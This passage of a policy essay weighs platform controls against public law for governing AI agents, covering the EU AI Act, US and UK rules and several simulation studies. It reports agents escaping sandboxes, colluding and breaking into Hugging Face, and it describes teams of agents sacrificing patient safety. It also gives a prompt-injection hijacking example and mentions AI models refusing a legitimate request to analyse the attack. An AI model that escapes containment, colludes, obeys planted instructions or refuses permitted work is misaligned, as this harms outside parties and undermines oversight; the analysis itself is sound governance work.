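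The proof uses programs of the form "solve this puzzle, then open the safe". If the puzzle has no solution, the program searches forever and never opens the safe, so it is safe to run exactly when the puzzle is unsolvable. A rulebook that approved all the safe programs and no others would identify every computation that never ends. Anyone can identify the computations that do end by running them and waiting. Together, the two methods would determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do. For instance, a program might search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. To certify this program as safe, the gatekeeper would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture.

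Some requirements are harder still, because no rulebook can confirm every violation of them either. Two examples are that a program's published output must not depend on a secret and that the program must eventually answer every request.

These results weaken the case for platform controls less than they might seem to. They concern approving a whole program before it runs, but a policy engine in front of the safe only has to detect an attempt to open it, and Pérez-Acle agrees that monitoring a program as it runs catches every violation of a prohibition. A gatekeeper can also use a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse, without having to reach a verdict on every program. Hard cases were rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, although an attacker could write one deliberately.

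### Rules that need judgement

Some rules are hard to enforce because nobody can say exactly what they forbid. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, considers a purchasing agent much like the office manager's. The agent may order only from approved suppliers, and purchases above €5,000 need a person's approval. Software can enforce both rules because it can check the supplier and price before the order goes out, and the rules leave little to interpret. The agent must also rank suppliers in a way that is fair, explainable and open to challenge. Koch considers this requirement a poor candidate for automatic enforcement because it calls for open-ended judgement. A firm should instead pursue it through the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of unusual cases.

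Better engineering may not change this. *Metis AI* (2026) draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's account of "essentially contested" concepts, such as justice, democracy and fairness. People permanently and legitimately dispute how to apply these concepts correctly, but software needs a definition it can compute. If the firm defines a fair ranking as one that puts the cheapest supplier first, the engine can apply that definition perfectly. A supplier that charges more because it pays its staff properly could still call the ranking unfair, and applying the definition without error would not resolve that objection.

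Supporters of computable law tend to accept this point and limit their claims. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that words like "reasonable" and "good faith" resist formalisation by design. It proposes to encode only suitable areas, such as tax, financial regulation, data protection and rules for operating machines. *Closing the Loop* (2026) adds that software can check the structure of a judgement it can't make, such as whether a constitutional balancing test discusses every right at stake. The firm's engine could similarly check that the agent compared three quotes and recorded a reason for its choice, but not whether the reason was good.

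However, financial regulation is not entirely computable. It includes rules against discrimination in lending, which software can break even when it follows all its instructions.

### Checking every action

The easiest premise to support is that platform controls can act faster than human reviewers or courts. Kaptein and colleagues argue that a fleet of agents generates more approval requests than people can meaningfully review. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that courts are also slow, answering questions about an agent's conduct after the fact, if at all. Joshi and colleagues' policy engine made decisions more than 1,600 times faster than the typical volunteer in Hossain and colleagues' test of approval prompts.

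But checking every action doesn't guarantee an acceptable overall result. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, simulated a lender with 200 automated components that decide on loans. The three researchers work at the AI laboratory of the bank Santander. Their simulation has two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy on average. One group has "thin files", meaning sparse credit records, so the lender's estimates of their creditworthiness are less certain. Each component calculates a cautious score:

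r̂ = μ − λs + ε

Here μ is the estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness, s is the uncertainty of estimates for the applicant's group, λ is how heavily the component penalises uncertainty, and ε is random noise. The component approves the loan if the score reaches a threshold.

In the simulation, s is 0.30 for applicants with full files and 0.65 for those with thin files, and λ starts at about 0.3. Without the noise, an applicant with an estimate of 0.5 would score 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.41 with a full file and 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.305 with a thin one. If the threshold were 0.35, only the applicant with the full file would get the loan.

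An equal-treatment rule required every component to give the same decision to applicants with the same score in the same circumstances. All 200 components obeyed it every time, but over 400 steps they grew more cautious in response to a shared signal about loan losses. The researchers had set a limit of 5 percentage points on the gap between the two groups' approval rates. Averaged over 20 runs, the gap rose from 5 points to 41.

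So agents that each obey their rules can jointly produce a forbidden result, though the researchers don't estimate how often this happens. The components are formulas rather than language models, and the researchers don't expect the size of the effect to carry over to real lending. The number of components also matters less than the title suggests, because a single component using this formula would also turn away more thin-file applicants and still pass its check. The rule requires only that equal scores get equal decisions, so checking for compliance can't reveal that the scores themselves put one group at a disadvantage.

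The remedy in the simulation was another platform control, a monitor that measured the gap in approval rates across the whole population of components. Whenever the gap exceeded the limit, the system reduced some components' authority and corrected the rest of the population in proportion to the excess. This held the gap at 5.2 points. The result is encouraging for supporters of platform design, but the monitor was idealised. It measured the true gap directly, whereas a bank would have to cope with delays and unreliable data on who belongs to which group. The researchers also didn't measure what the intervention would cost the business.

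A further simulation tested whether monitoring a whole population of agents could give earlier warning. One monitor counted forbidden actions, and another compared the overall pattern of behaviour with an expected pattern. The pattern monitor raised the alarm a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 steps for the count. However, the researchers had designed the scenario so that the mix of harmless actions shifted first, which a pattern monitor is good at detecting.

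### Why a team can be less safe than one agent

The lending components never communicated. Agents that divide a job can go wrong in another way, because each may treat the safety of the whole as another agent's task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model as the single agent.

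One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching the required 27 would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

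Teams of agents sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team of copies of a model will behave by testing the model alone, and a team's good result on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

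The researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts to find out why. Teams were less likely to test the finished software, to discover that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it when they did. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but they explained the recommender results less well. A programming agent that stays within its assigned module is following instructions, which is usually what its user wants.

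Several remedies had little effect. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The researchers got better results by naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, and by having the project manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. The table gives the sepsis results across models.

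| Arrangement | Increase in sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| Safety specification | 15.2 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 points |
| Single agent | 24.1 points |

The combination was also the most reliable arrangement for the recommender, though with one model it closed only part of the gap. In a separate test on writing consulting proposals, an independent "ethics lead" made one model's proposals more ethical than the single agent's. Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic, and nobody has repeated the experiment with another company's models.

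These findings support one form of platform design. The successful remedy was partly architectural because it involved permission to change any file, which a platform grants. But reviewing each module, the remedy most like checking each action, was among those that failed.

### What operators know

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes Maureen Ohlhausen, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, on why regulators start at a disadvantage. They have to learn how an industry works now and where it is heading, but the information is scattered across the industry, takes a long time to collect, and may be out of date by the time they have it. Gardhouse and colleagues also point to limited institutional capacity to monitor what agents do. An engineer at the company that operates the runtime can look up yesterday's blocked orders in a few minutes, while a ministry would have to know the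 orders existed and then ask for them.

But a company that knows how to prevent a harm may still have no reason to do so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when an agent acts on corrupted information, the loss may fall on the other party to the deal. That party can't tell whether a company governs its agents well, so it has no reason to favour one that does. The economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the market for used cars, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones and so won't pay extra for quality. Audits and certificates that are expensive to fake can help a careful company stand out. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that disclosure won't be enough where the harm to outsiders is large and hidden, and that liability rules have to supply the incentive in those cases.

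Companies can also use what they know to influence the rules. *Law Proofing the Future* describes how dominant firms write their own internal processes into technical standards and present them as best practice, which puts competitors with different systems at a disadvantage. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that AI companies should not own or operate the legal infrastructure that governs their agents, because nobody should judge their own case, and proposes an independent registry instead.

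In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The sandboxes OpenAI had relied on to contain the agents failed.

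OpenAI had other controls that it wasn't using. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company did not run its monitors of the models' reasoning on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later test, the agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT.

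Supporters of platform design can reasonably take this as a reason to use several controls together, so that one can fail without disaster. But OpenAI made these estimates after the event, when it knew what to look for. The incident also weakens the premise about knowledge. One team at the company had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise how significant it was. Ohlhausen's complaint about scattered information evidently applies inside a single company too. Nobody was better placed than OpenAI to watch these agents, and it left the monitors off. (California has since sued the company over its safeguards.)

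Other controls failed by blocking too much. Hugging Face's staff asked leading AI models to analyse the attack, but the models refused. SANS, a security training organisation, explains that the models' guardrails couldn't reliably distinguish people responding to an attack from people carrying one out. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) points out that OpenAI had deliberately loosened the same kind of guardrail for its evaluation. Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, now advises firms to vet such a model before they need it.

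### Controls that travel with the product

The maker of a popular agent runtime can make payments above €200 require approval by default, and firms in Lisbon and Manila can get the change in the same update, without new legislation. Shared protocols can reach further than any one product. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the Model Context Protocol, the Agent2Agent Protocol and the Agent Payments Protocol as the emerging layer on which agents from different organisations depend.

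It also judges that the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour is less mature, so the technology for connecting agents is currently spreading ahead of it. A company can also withdraw a control as easily as it introduced it. If customers complain about the approval requests, the company may switch them off in both cities in its next update.

A bigger difficulty is that a product's controls reach only the people who use it. Hugging Face had a good reason to switch to a model outside the providers' guardrails, but a fraudster can do the same. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it in their own runtime, with no policy engine or approval prompts. *Law at the Speed of AI* accepts that containment has no effect on people who run their agents elsewhere. A chip can tie a robot's credentials to its body, but the operator of a software agent can move it to another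 server. Agents run outside the platforms may soon be very capable, since OpenAI expects open-source models to become comparable in ability to the models behind the July attack.

Even so, an agent depends on systems outside its own runtime. The fraudster's agent still has to use the supplier's website and a payment network, and their controls apply whichever model it runs on. *Law at the Speed of AI* relies on this dependence. Any organisation can decide by itself to deal only with registered agents, and harm across the economy falls further as more participants register.

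Refusing to deal with unregistered agents works best when the agent needs the other side's cooperation. A supplier can refuse an unregistered agent's order if it recognises the customer as an agent, but an undeclared agent may use the website as a person would. A break-in is harder to stop this way because the intruder doesn't ask for permission. The target can rely only on its own security, and it may not have the money or expertise of an AI company.

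### When the argument holds

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues set out the conditions under which they expect their lending controls to work, which also apply to other uses of agents. Every important action must pass through a point where software can stop it. Software must be able to measure the harm against a written threshold. The platform must detect the problem and respond before serious damage occurs. If any of these conditions is not met, or if false alarms cause unacceptable harm to the business or its customers, the researchers would narrow the controls or reject them for that use.

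The July break-in suggests two more conditions. A second control must work when the first fails, and the operator must have a reason to keep both switched on. The operator may have such a reason if it bears the loss itself or if an outsider can check what it is doing.

The purchasing agent nearly meets all of these conditions. Its payments go through one card, €400 is an exact limit, the policy engine provides a second check, and the firm loses its own money if it gets the settings wrong. A bank's lending agents meet them only if the bank measures approval rates by group and acts on what it finds, and the applicants a failure would harm can't see whether it does. The fair ranking of suppliers doesn't meet the condition on measurement, so people still need to judge it. An attacker who runs an agent on a downloaded model and a private server has removed all the controls at that end, and better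 controls on commercial agents won't restore them.

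## What public policy instruments require of agents

When a firm's hiring agent rejects an applicant, she can't see the firm's policy engine or logs, so she can't tell whether the agent treated her fairly. The firm may never check either, because its accounts don't show when a bad ranking has made it miss a good candidate. Public authorities can give the firm a reason to check. The table sorts their main instruments by how they work. The examples come from the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and which Gardhouse and colleagues call the most globally prominent instrument for governing AI.

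| Instrument | How it works | Example from the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Duties before release | A company must test, document or register a product before selling it | The developer of a hiring system declares that it meets the Act's requirements |
| Duties during use | A company must operate the product in a certain way | An employer assigns a trained person to oversee the system |
| Disclosure and incident reporting | A company must give information to regulators, customers or the public | A developer reports a serious incident |
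| Official standards | A recognised body works out the technical detail of a general duty | A standard describes how to measure accuracy |
| Guidance | An authority explains how it reads the law or what it recommends | The European Commission publishes draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk |
| Powers to withdraw a product | An authority takes the product off the market | A national regulator orders a recall |

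Liability is another policy instrument, since firms that may have to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it even where regulators don't inspect.

Some of the voluntary instruments have more force than the table suggests. Companies don't have to follow an official standard, but those that do are presumed to have complied with the AI Act. Guidance can weaken a law as well as explain it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that regulators' enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm that followed their guidance will only have to put things right for the future, which turns an apparently absolute duty into something closer to due diligence.

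### Is a hiring agent high-risk?

Suppose the office manager's firm needs an accounts clerk and buys an agent designed for recruitment. The agent posts the vacancy, reads the CVs, checks qualifications through an outside service, ranks the applicants, invites the top five to interview and emails the rest. One company trained the model, another built the agent, and the firm is the deployer.

The agent is almost certainly an AI system under the AI Act. The definition covers a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A ranked list and a rejection email are both outputs of this kind. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* concludes that the existing definitions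 of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them, though it describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary.

Most of the EU AI Act's substantive requirements apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device or a machine, or if it is intended for use in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, such as employment. An agent sold to rank job applicants is therefore high-risk, while a chatbot that answers employees' general questions probably isn't. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* advises firms to write down and approve their reasons for classifying a system as high-risk or not.

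Agents that can do many jobs are harder to classify. Instead of buying a recruitment agent, a firm might give its purchasing agent access to applicants' files and ask for a shortlist. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* describes a similar case, a team connecting a document summariser to hiring records, and recommends reviewing the classification whenever an agent's purpose, data, tools or affected users change. But these changes can be too gradual for anyone to notice. Joshi and colleagues cite an account of financial firms that gradually relaxed an agent's confirmation requirements and raised its limits, until it had the powers of a high-risk system but was still overseen as a cautious pilot.

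According to Gardhouse and colleagues, draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer doesn't help if the provider's other materials suggest that the system can rank applicants.

If the provider did exclude such uses and the firm goes ahead anyway, the firm legally becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, normally obliges the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The office manager's firm could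 become the legal provider of a hiring system without the information needed to show that it complies. This seems fair to the original provider, whose warning the firm ignored, but it does not help the applicants.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet, because the amending regulation postponed them from August 2026. The National Law Review gives the new date for Annex III systems, including those used in employment, as 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028. According to the regulation, the duties were delayed partly because technical standards were late and partly because member states were slow to set up their authorities. Some other parts of the Act already apply, including the rules for general-purpose models and the ban on harmful manipulation, which the European Commission considers particularly relevant to agents. Transparency rules for agents that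 interact with people have also applied since August 2026.

### What each company has to do

The company that trained the model must document the model's training and testing, and must give developers the information they need for their own compliance. If the model is among the most capable, the Act treats it as posing "systemic risk", and the company must also evaluate and reduce that risk. A model's autonomy and use of tools can affect whether it is classified this way. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details, and Gardhouse and colleagues counted 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta.

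The Code suits agents better than the rest of the Act does. It calls for tests of a model working with tools over several steps, as it would inside an agent, and for attention to collusion between AI systems. It also names four risks that the provider of a systemic-risk model must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on the list, so if a model tends to rank women's CVs lower, its provider may regard this as a problem for whoever builds or uses the hiring agent, although the tendency may be easier to correct in the model.

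The agent's developer has the most duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation, disclose how accurate the system is and how its performance varies between groups of people, and register it in an EU database. It must also examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool after discovering that it marked down CVs that mentioned women's activities. The Act lets developers look for such biases using data that would otherwise be off limits, such as applicants' ethnic backgrounds. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the procedure assumes a single round, in which the developer brings in the sensitive data, measures the bias, corrects it and deletes the data. An agent that adapts to new tasks would need repeated checks.

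Accuracy is hard to define for a hiring agent. A developer can test an image-recognition system on pictures that people have already labelled, but there is no agreed correct answer for who would make the best accounts clerk, and sensible recruiters would rank the same CVs differently. Gardhouse and colleagues make the same point about an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. Official standards won't resolve this, because they describe ways to measure accuracy without setting a level that is good enough. The committee that drafts them comes largely from industry. In most cases the developer assesses its own compliance, and nobody outside the company approves the system before it goes on sale.

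The firm that uses the agent has fewer duties. It must follow the developer's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, make sure the input data are sufficiently representative, monitor the agent and keep its logs. If it has reason to think the agent endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it. It must also tell applicants that it is using the agent. If the agent contributes to a decision that significantly affects someone, the firm must explain the agent's role to that person.

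A private employer doesn't have to carry out the AI Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights before it starts using an agent. That duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that judge creditworthiness or set certain insurance terms. Data protection law may require a separate assessment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al., 2026) stresses that companies supplying agents are subject to the AI Act, data protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act at the same time.

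An applicant who suspects that the agent discriminated against her can complain to the national regulator. The AI Act gives individuals no right to sue, but she may have a case under other EU law.

### Oversight on paper and in practice

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the hiring agent, the developer might build a screen that shows which parts of a CV affected its ranking, or instruct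 the firm deploying the agent to have a recruiter read twenty rejected CVs every week.

The developer must design the agent for oversight and tell the deployer how to carry it out, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act doesn't require the deployer to do so. The deployer's general duty to follow instructions doesn't clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms, and its monitoring duty requires only that it watch the agent and suspend it if risks emerge. They consider the omission strange because the deployer is the company closest to what the agent does.

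The wording of the deployer's duties only partly supports this. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use a system in accordance with its instructions, and must give the overseers the necessary authority and support. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* therefore counts competent human oversight among the deployer's concrete duties. If the instructions clearly tell the firm to have a recruiter read twenty rejected CVs a week and nobody reads any, the firm does not seem to be following them.

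The gap is more serious where the instructions are vague, or where oversight would require the firm to build its own tools, such as a system that compares the agent's rankings with its recruiters' choices. Gardhouse and colleagues have good grounds for saying that the duty is unclear, but their stronger conclusion, that deployers don't have to implement the oversight measures at all, goes further than the text.

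Clearer wording might not change much in practice. IAPP reports that some firms already cite an organisation chart as proof of oversight. A recruiter with every qualification the Act requires could still approve 300 rejections in an afternoon without reading them, just as Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

Article 14 also depends on people being able to follow what a system is doing and halt or reverse it in time. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that people can do this with agents. Someone must specify the trigger for an automatic shutdown in advance, which is difficult if the agent is doing something new, and a rollback needs a safe state to return to. If the hiring agent has already emailed 300 rejections, stopping it only prevents further ones. The firm can write to the rejected candidates again, but the strongest may already have accepted other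 jobs.

The developer also can't explain the agent's rankings to the firm without knowing a good deal about the model. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's disclosure duties for model providers too general for this purpose. The Code of Practice lists loss of control as a risk but offers almost no specific measures for overseeing agents beyond a brief reference to making a model's reasoning visible.

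### Classification, tools and enforcement

Companies may be unsure whether a system is high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts examined 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. The AppliedAI Initiative published that study in March 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the final Act, so it shows how unclear the proposal was. The figure may be different now, particularly since the Commission has issued its draft guidelines.

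Some cases remain hard to classify. An agent that trains staff on the job might or might not count as part of a vocational training institution. An agent that analyses leases might be doing ordinary office work, but if a lease is litigated, its analysis starts to resemble evaluating evidence for a court.

The service that checks the applicants' qualifications is harder to place under the Act. Its maker is neither a model provider nor a system provider, so the maker falls outside the core categories even though the agent depends on the service. The European Union's amending regulation requires the developer of a high-risk system and the supplier of a tool to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the developer needs to comply. The requirement doesn't cover tools that are publicly available under a free and open-source licence. It also works only if the developer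 knows who the supplier is. If the agent finds a checking service by itself, or the firm connects one after buying the agent, the developer may not know that there is a supplier to make an agreement with.

Similar difficulties arise after something goes wrong. Developers must report serious incidents when they can establish a causal link to their system. Suppose the checking service returns an outdated record, the model misreads it, and the firm has set the agent to reject applicants without review. Each company would hold part of the evidence. The developer must investigate, but the Act doesn't specifically require it to report its findings.

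Which regulator is responsible depends on who trained the model. Under the amending regulation, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and regulated products. National authorities supervise most other systems. The developers of two nearly identical hiring agents could therefore answer to different regulators, while a firm using both agents would still answer to its national one. If a national authority suspects a breach involving a system the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

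Both the AI Office and the national authorities can demand documents, inspect premises, impose fines and order a company to withdraw or recall a system. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until it complies. In some circumstances, authorities can ask third parties to cut off the interface through which customers reach a system. This could work quickly for an agent that runs on its developer's servers, but authorities cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

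Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the regulators have enough people to use these powers. The AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, against a goal of 140, and some of its six units did not work on enforcement. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 200 people working on the Act and 100 in the AI safety unit, but pay is one obstacle to hiring them.

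| Employer | Base pay for technical roles (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000 to 109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 126,000 to 175,000 |
| METR | 200,000 to 340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | 241,000 to 422,000, sometimes above 724,000 |

Gardhouse and colleagues note that METR alone employs 30 people, and it concentrates on the risks of agents built on frontier models. The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI Office, which doesn't have to do all its own testing. It can appoint outside experts and recover its costs from companies that break the rules, and the Commission has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. But the count of 125 predates the July regulation, which gave the Office more systems to supervise. Under the regulation, the Office is to receive "adequate resources", subject to the EU's budget procedure.

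### American rules for developers and advice on agents

The AI Act attaches duties to models and systems, and a system's duties depend largely on its intended use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) instead apply to large developers of the most advanced models. They require these companies to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents, regardless of what their customers use the models for.

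Under this approach, a developer's duties don't depend on whether an agent is "for" hiring, so a customer can't change them by giving the agent a new job. But Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the two statutes may not cover the risks of highly capable agents that smaller companies build or use. In the hiring example, the model's provider would probably have duties under the statutes, but the company that built the agent wouldn't if it is small, and neither would the firm. The applicant worries that the agent will unfairly reject her. That would be a serious wrong, but legislators wrote these laws to address catastrophic risks.

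US federal agencies have mostly relied on standards and advice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which Joshi and colleagues take as a sign that standards for agents are still being written. NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework organises a company's work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). It helps a firm decide what it needs to control, but it doesn't specify how software should decide whether to let a particular order through. AIUC-1, a private certification standard, likewise requires firms to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions" but leaves the mechanism to them. Joshi and colleagues emphasise this gap partly because their own policy engine is meant to fill it, but a firm that adopted either document would still have to write the rules its software applies.

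The most specific official advice comes from cybersecurity agencies. The US agencies CISA and NSA issued a joint advisory on agents with their Five Eyes counterparts in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to Joshi and colleagues, it recommends checking an agent's permissions each time it calls a tool, not only at start-up. If the firm withdraws the hiring agent's access to applicants' files while the agent is running, a check at every call blocks its next attempt to open them, while a check only at start-up might let it keep reading CVs until somebody restarts it. The advisory also calls for a durable record of what the agent did and on whose authority, because the chain of decisions behind an agent's action often can't be reproduced. Engineers already propose platform controls like these, and a firm that ignores the agencies' recommendations doesn't in itself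 break any law.

American bank regulators have so far left the details of governing AI agents to the banks. Their joint April 2026 guidance on model risk management, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote, but says that each bank remains responsible for governing the systems the guidance doesn't cover. A bank that uses an agent to approve loans is therefore answerable for it but has to work out for itself how to govern it well.

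### Does regulation assume that a person is in control?

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that many existing rules assume a firm's people control how its activities are done, and that agents undermine this assumption. Regulators therefore hold the firm responsible for those activities and expect it to identify the risks, put safeguards in place, watch for failures and correct them. For example, a human recruiter can say in advance how she will choose between candidates, and her manager can ask her afterwards why she turned somebody down.

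A firm that uses an agent sets the goal and leaves the agent to choose the means. The agent may bring in other agents or tools that nobody at the firm has heard of, and it may give a plausible but false explanation of a decision. Knowledge is also scattered along the supply chain. A firm using an agent to choose an accounts clerk doesn't know how the underlying model tends to fail, while the model's provider knows this but doesn't know that the model is being used for hiring. The paper concludes that regulation needs to reach the suppliers as well as the firm, which would remain primarily responsible.

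The argument is most persuasive for laws that require reasonable care. To decide whether a firm was careful, a regulator must determine what the firm could have foreseen and prevented, which may not be much when an agent is involved. The argument is less persuasive for laws that require a result. Under European data protection law, an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is responsible for the processing, and regulators have refused to accept a machine's autonomy as an excuse.

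The Dutch tax authority tried this defence after its scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no person had decided to discriminate and blamed a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument, holding that whoever deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it. The office manager's firm should expect the same reply if it blames its hiring agent.

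The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't assume that a human is in control. It sets up schemes to certify self-driving vehicles and their operators, including what is in effect a driving test for the vehicle. Such a test is possible because driving is a single activity with familiar dangers. It would be much harder to devise one for an agent that does tasks as different as ordering paper and ranking job applicants.

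The UK's Online Safety Act rests on an assumption about who produces or shares content, which limits what the regulator, Ofcom, can investigate. The Act covers services on which people encounter content that other users have generated, uploaded or shared. When Ofcom investigated the platform X over illegal AI-generated images, it could examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risk that users would see them there, but it had no power to investigate how the standalone Grok service created them.

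British firms also have little official guidance on agents. In July 2026, the UK's data protection, financial and communications regulators were still researching or consulting on guidance for autonomous AI. The data protection regulator's existing AI guidance covers only the kinds of system that predate generative AI. A British employer that uses an AI agent for hiring must still comply with data protection law, but no official guidance explains how to do so when the software chooses its own methods.

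This kind of uncertainty can discourage firms from monitoring their agents closely. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that thorough monitoring produces evidence that a firm knew about a problem, while a firm that barely monitors can plausibly claim ignorance. An employer that checks every month how its agent ranks men and women may be creating evidence that a regulator later uses against it. The AI Act will make it harder for employers to claim ignorance once they have to keep logs, but it doesn't expressly require them to search those logs for discrimination.

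## The argument for relying on public rules

An employer that never checks how its hiring agent ranks men and women saves itself work and legal risk, while the women it wrongly rejects bear the cost. The argument for governing agents mainly through public rules begins with cases like this. It has four premises:

1. Companies do too little to prevent harms that fall on outsiders.
2. Rules that bind the public need an author whom the public can challenge.
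3. People whom an agent injures need a remedy.
4. Only the law can bind those who refuse to take part in voluntary schemes.

Evidence about how companies behave can support or weaken the claim that they neglect outsiders. The claim about who should write the rules concerns legitimacy, so someone could hold it even if every company wrote excellent rules.

### What companies build without being told to

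Somebody has to pay for agent infrastructure, such as the IDs and rollbacks that Chan and colleagues describe. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan asked how much of it companies would build without government help. The amount depends on what their customers want.

| Purpose | Examples | Companies' incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Helping users control agents | Spending limits, previews of actions, undo functions | Strong, because users prefer agents they can control |
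| Helping agents deal with websites and other agents | Ways to tell legitimate agents from malicious ones, shared protocols | Strong, because an agent that websites turn away is less useful |
| Managing systemic risks | Shared monitoring, emergency circuit breakers | Weaker, because buyers rarely choose an agent for its effect on everyone else |

Suppose several businesses use the same company's agent to manage their inventory. An attacker who hides one instruction on a supplier's website could hijack the agents at all of them. Each business might notice only an odd order or two, but shared monitoring would pool anonymised records from all of them and could reveal the pattern. A circuit breaker would then temporarily restrict the agents, as stock exchanges suspend trading when prices move violently. A business that paid for either measure would mostly be protecting others, and competitors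 may be reluctant to share information. Chan points out that the US government created a council to watch for system-wide financial risks only after the 2008 crisis, and standardised circuit breakers only after the 1987 crash.

Companies also have some reasons to serve their own users badly. A developer might set the default spending limit too high, or hide the undo function for certain actions. Chan therefore applied three further tests to the infrastructure that companies do build:

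- **Security** is how well it resists attackers. Buyers often overlook security, but companies led the move to encrypted web traffic, and demand for security tends to rise after a well-publicised failure.
- **Neutrality** is whether it works well for every company's agents. A platform that also sells agents might favour its own.
- **Interoperability** is whether it works with rival systems. A business can't move its profile from Google Maps to Yelp, and an agent's reputation might be just as hard to move.

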